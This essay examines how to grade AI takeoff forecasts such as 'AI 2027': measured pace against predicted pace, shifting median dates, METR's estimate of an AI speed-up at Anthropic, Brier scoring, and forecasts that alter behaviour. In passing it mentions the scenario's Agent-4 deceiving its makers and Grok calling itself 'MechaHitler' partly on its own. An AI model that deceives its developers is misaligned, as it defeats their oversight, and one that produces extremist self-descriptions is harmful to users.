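Kokotajlo published the earlier of his two scenarios, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He and his co-authors credit it with predicting export controls, expensive training runs, chain-of-thought (in which a model reasons in words before it answers) and inference scaling (in which a model uses more computing power to answer). He has also acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in 2021. This is a good record for such an early scenario, but to score it, a grader would need to count all the predictions, not just the successful ones,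 and judge how surprising each was at the time.

The team graded *AI 2027* more systematically in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated how fast each measure was moving compared with the scenario. For example, a change that took twelve months instead of the predicted six moved at half the predicted pace. The overall estimate was roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace.

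| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading developer's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A developer is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American developer over its rivals | 3–9 months | About 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the graders combined the measures. When they averaged within each category first, they got between 58 and 66 percent. When they counted every prediction equally, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. They preferred the lower figures because they are most uncertain about how capable an AI will be with a given amount of computing power, and they can track capability directly.

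One grade depends on whether the forecast is taken from the team's 2025 model or from the curve on its original graph, which contained an error. METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory among those in the model that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. The first comparison is the fairer test of the model, although readers in 2025 saw the curve with the error.

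The graders thought most of the descriptive predictions were on pace too, though some had been easy. They admit, for example, that developers already had written specifications for their models' behavior when the scenario came out. They couldn't settle a prediction that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24 unless a user provoked them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users wrote and partly on its own. A reader who commented on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a prediction that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

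The graders used the 65 percent pace to stretch the rest of the timeline. In the scenario, the takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication in April 2025. At 65 percent of the pace, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the start to December 2027. The end moves from December 2027 to about May 2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the graders estimated that the takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. In July 2026 they revised the pace to about 75 percent, which without that allowance would put the start in August 2027. A later estimate was 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and the method.

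Stretching the timeline is simple, but it assumes that everything keeps moving at the same fraction of the predicted speed. That assumption is least reliable during the takeoff, when AI is supposed to change the pace of progress.

### The dates moved later, then earlier

The forecasters changed their dates several times. When the team published the scenario, Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project. He suggested that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly.

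| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecasts in the table are for different milestones, so they don't form a single trend. Coding is fully automated when a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar. A company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on that AI than have the best human researchers in the world without AI.

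The forecast dates moved later during 2025. Lifland's median for human-level AI went from 2031 in April to 2035 in November. In December, AI Futures Project reported that its new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, largely because the new model had AI speeding up research less before that point.

In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again, by about a year and a half. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says agentic coding had progressed faster than expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought full automation would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four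 months each, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. New measurements led to the shorter doubling time, but the lower requirement was mostly Kokotajlo's judgement, so a reader could accept one change and reject the other.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic. All the forecasters in the new update by Lifland and colleagues now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately and substantially slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They wrote that if METR is right, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

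This speed-up contradicted the assumption that had pushed the team's dates later in December 2025. The forecasters projected it forward in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, extending the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation gave late 2027, and extending the staff's reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. They also ran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

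The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rely heavily on data from Anthropic. Even with the most aggressive settings, fewer than 4 percent of the model's simulated futures had such a large speed-up, so the filtered forecast rests on a few unusual runs of a model that had just been wrong about the present. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but didn't reach a strong conclusion. They also published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

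The five-month lead depends on how one compares the measures. An overall speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to 2.4 for algorithms alone under the averaging rule. OpenBrain's multiplier is 2 with the latest version of Agent-1 and 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027, so by this rough method Anthropic was only slightly ahead of the scenario.

### Forecasters who expect it later

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if there was still nothing close to one by the end of 2028 even though nobody had slowed down. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks many of those who changed their minds in November had enough evidence to do so months before.

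METR was cautious about extending its findings. According to Infobae, it has no confidence in its conclusion that there are no serious bottlenecks for the next twelve months. Redwood's 6 percent figure predates the 2026 acceleration and is out of date, but one of Redwood's arguments still applies. It argued that AI can make engineers much faster before it greatly changes the overall pace of research, and that the very large speed-up comes only at a higher level of ability.

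Other sceptics could accept every number in METR's report. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expect the same test scores can still expect human-level AI at very different times, because they disagree about how much the tests show. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. If test scores improve twice as fast, Lifland has a strong reason to change his predicted date, but someone who thinks the tests leave out most of what makes a researcher useful has only a weak one.

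### Scoring a miss

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Forecasters average their scores over many questions, and a lower average is better.

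Under this rule, a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she actually believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 30 percent chance. If she reports 30 percent, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. Reporting 50 percent to seem cautious raises it to 0.25, and reporting 0 to seem decisive raises it to 0.30.

Lifland and colleagues report a miss that can serve as an example. Less than three months before the November update, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than 4 percent to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. If the event happened, a forecast of exactly 4 percent has a penalty of

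(0.04 − 1)² = 0.9216

and the actual penalty is slightly higher, because the forecast was below 4 percent. If the event didn't happen, the penalty is at most 0.0016.

It isn't certain that AI sped up Anthropic's progress at least 1.7-fold. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the speedup from all causes had been only 1.3-fold, which would rule out a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. If there is a 60 percent chance that the true figure reaches 1.7, a forecast that gave it a 4 percent chance has an expected penalty of about 0.55. The forecast also came from a model, and Kokotajlo and Lifland often adjust their model's results before adopting them as their own view.

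A single miss is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who gives 4 percent to each of 25 events should expect one of them to happen, and if one does, their average Brier penalty is about 0.04, which is excellent. The Brier penalty also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. When an unlikely event happens, a forecast of 4 percent scores 0.92 and a forecast of 0.4 percent scores 0.99. A logarithmic penalty, −ln(p), separates the two more clearly, at 3.2 and 5.5. This matters for takeoff stories because the important events in them are often ones that most people consider very unlikely.

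Anthropic's prediction can be scored the same way in July 2027. Redwood's 6 percent forecast will score 0.88 if powerful AI has arrived by then and 0.004 if it hasn't. The 50 percent that Redwood attributes to Anthropic will score 0.25 either way. Redwood's forecast therefore has the better expected score if the true chance is below 28 percent, but one result won't show what the true chance was.

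### The part that nobody has scored

All the grades so far are for the period before the takeoff, when *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends. Success there is evidence that the team can extend a trend, but much weaker evidence about whether AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence in nine months, or whether Agent-4 would deceive its makers. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, has the same limitation because it lists the intelligence explosion of 2027–29 and the superintelligence of the 2030s as pending.

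In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that it would still be hard at the end of the year to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. A forecaster who expects a takeoff and one who expects AI to remain an ordinary tool could make the same predictions for 2026 and get the same score. To tell them apart, a grader would need questions that they answer differently and that can be settled early, such as how much research a company completes without human help.

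The second difficulty is that people may act on a forecast. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast with a call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, which AI Futures Project had already recommended in *AI 2040*. If readers follow this advice and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecast date will look wrong even though the warning worked.

Suppose the chance that such a researcher arrives in 2027 is 60 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 20 percent. The overall chance of arrival in 2027 is then 50 percent. If publishing that forecast frightens people enough to raise the chance of a slowdown to 50 percent, the overall chance falls to 35 percent, and the published figure is no longer correct. Publishing a forecast can also make it more likely to come true, for example if investors read that a breakthrough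 is near and pay for the chips that bring it about.

Lifland and colleagues deal with this by making their forecast void if there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. That could well happen. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. The forecasters should say in advance what counts as substantial. Otherwise, if the companies paused for six weeks and 2027 ended without a superhuman researcher, critics could call the forecast wrong and the forecasters could reply that it was void. A rule such as "every leading developer stops training larger models for at least three months" would settle the argument, but a forecaster whose warning led to such a pause would get no score.
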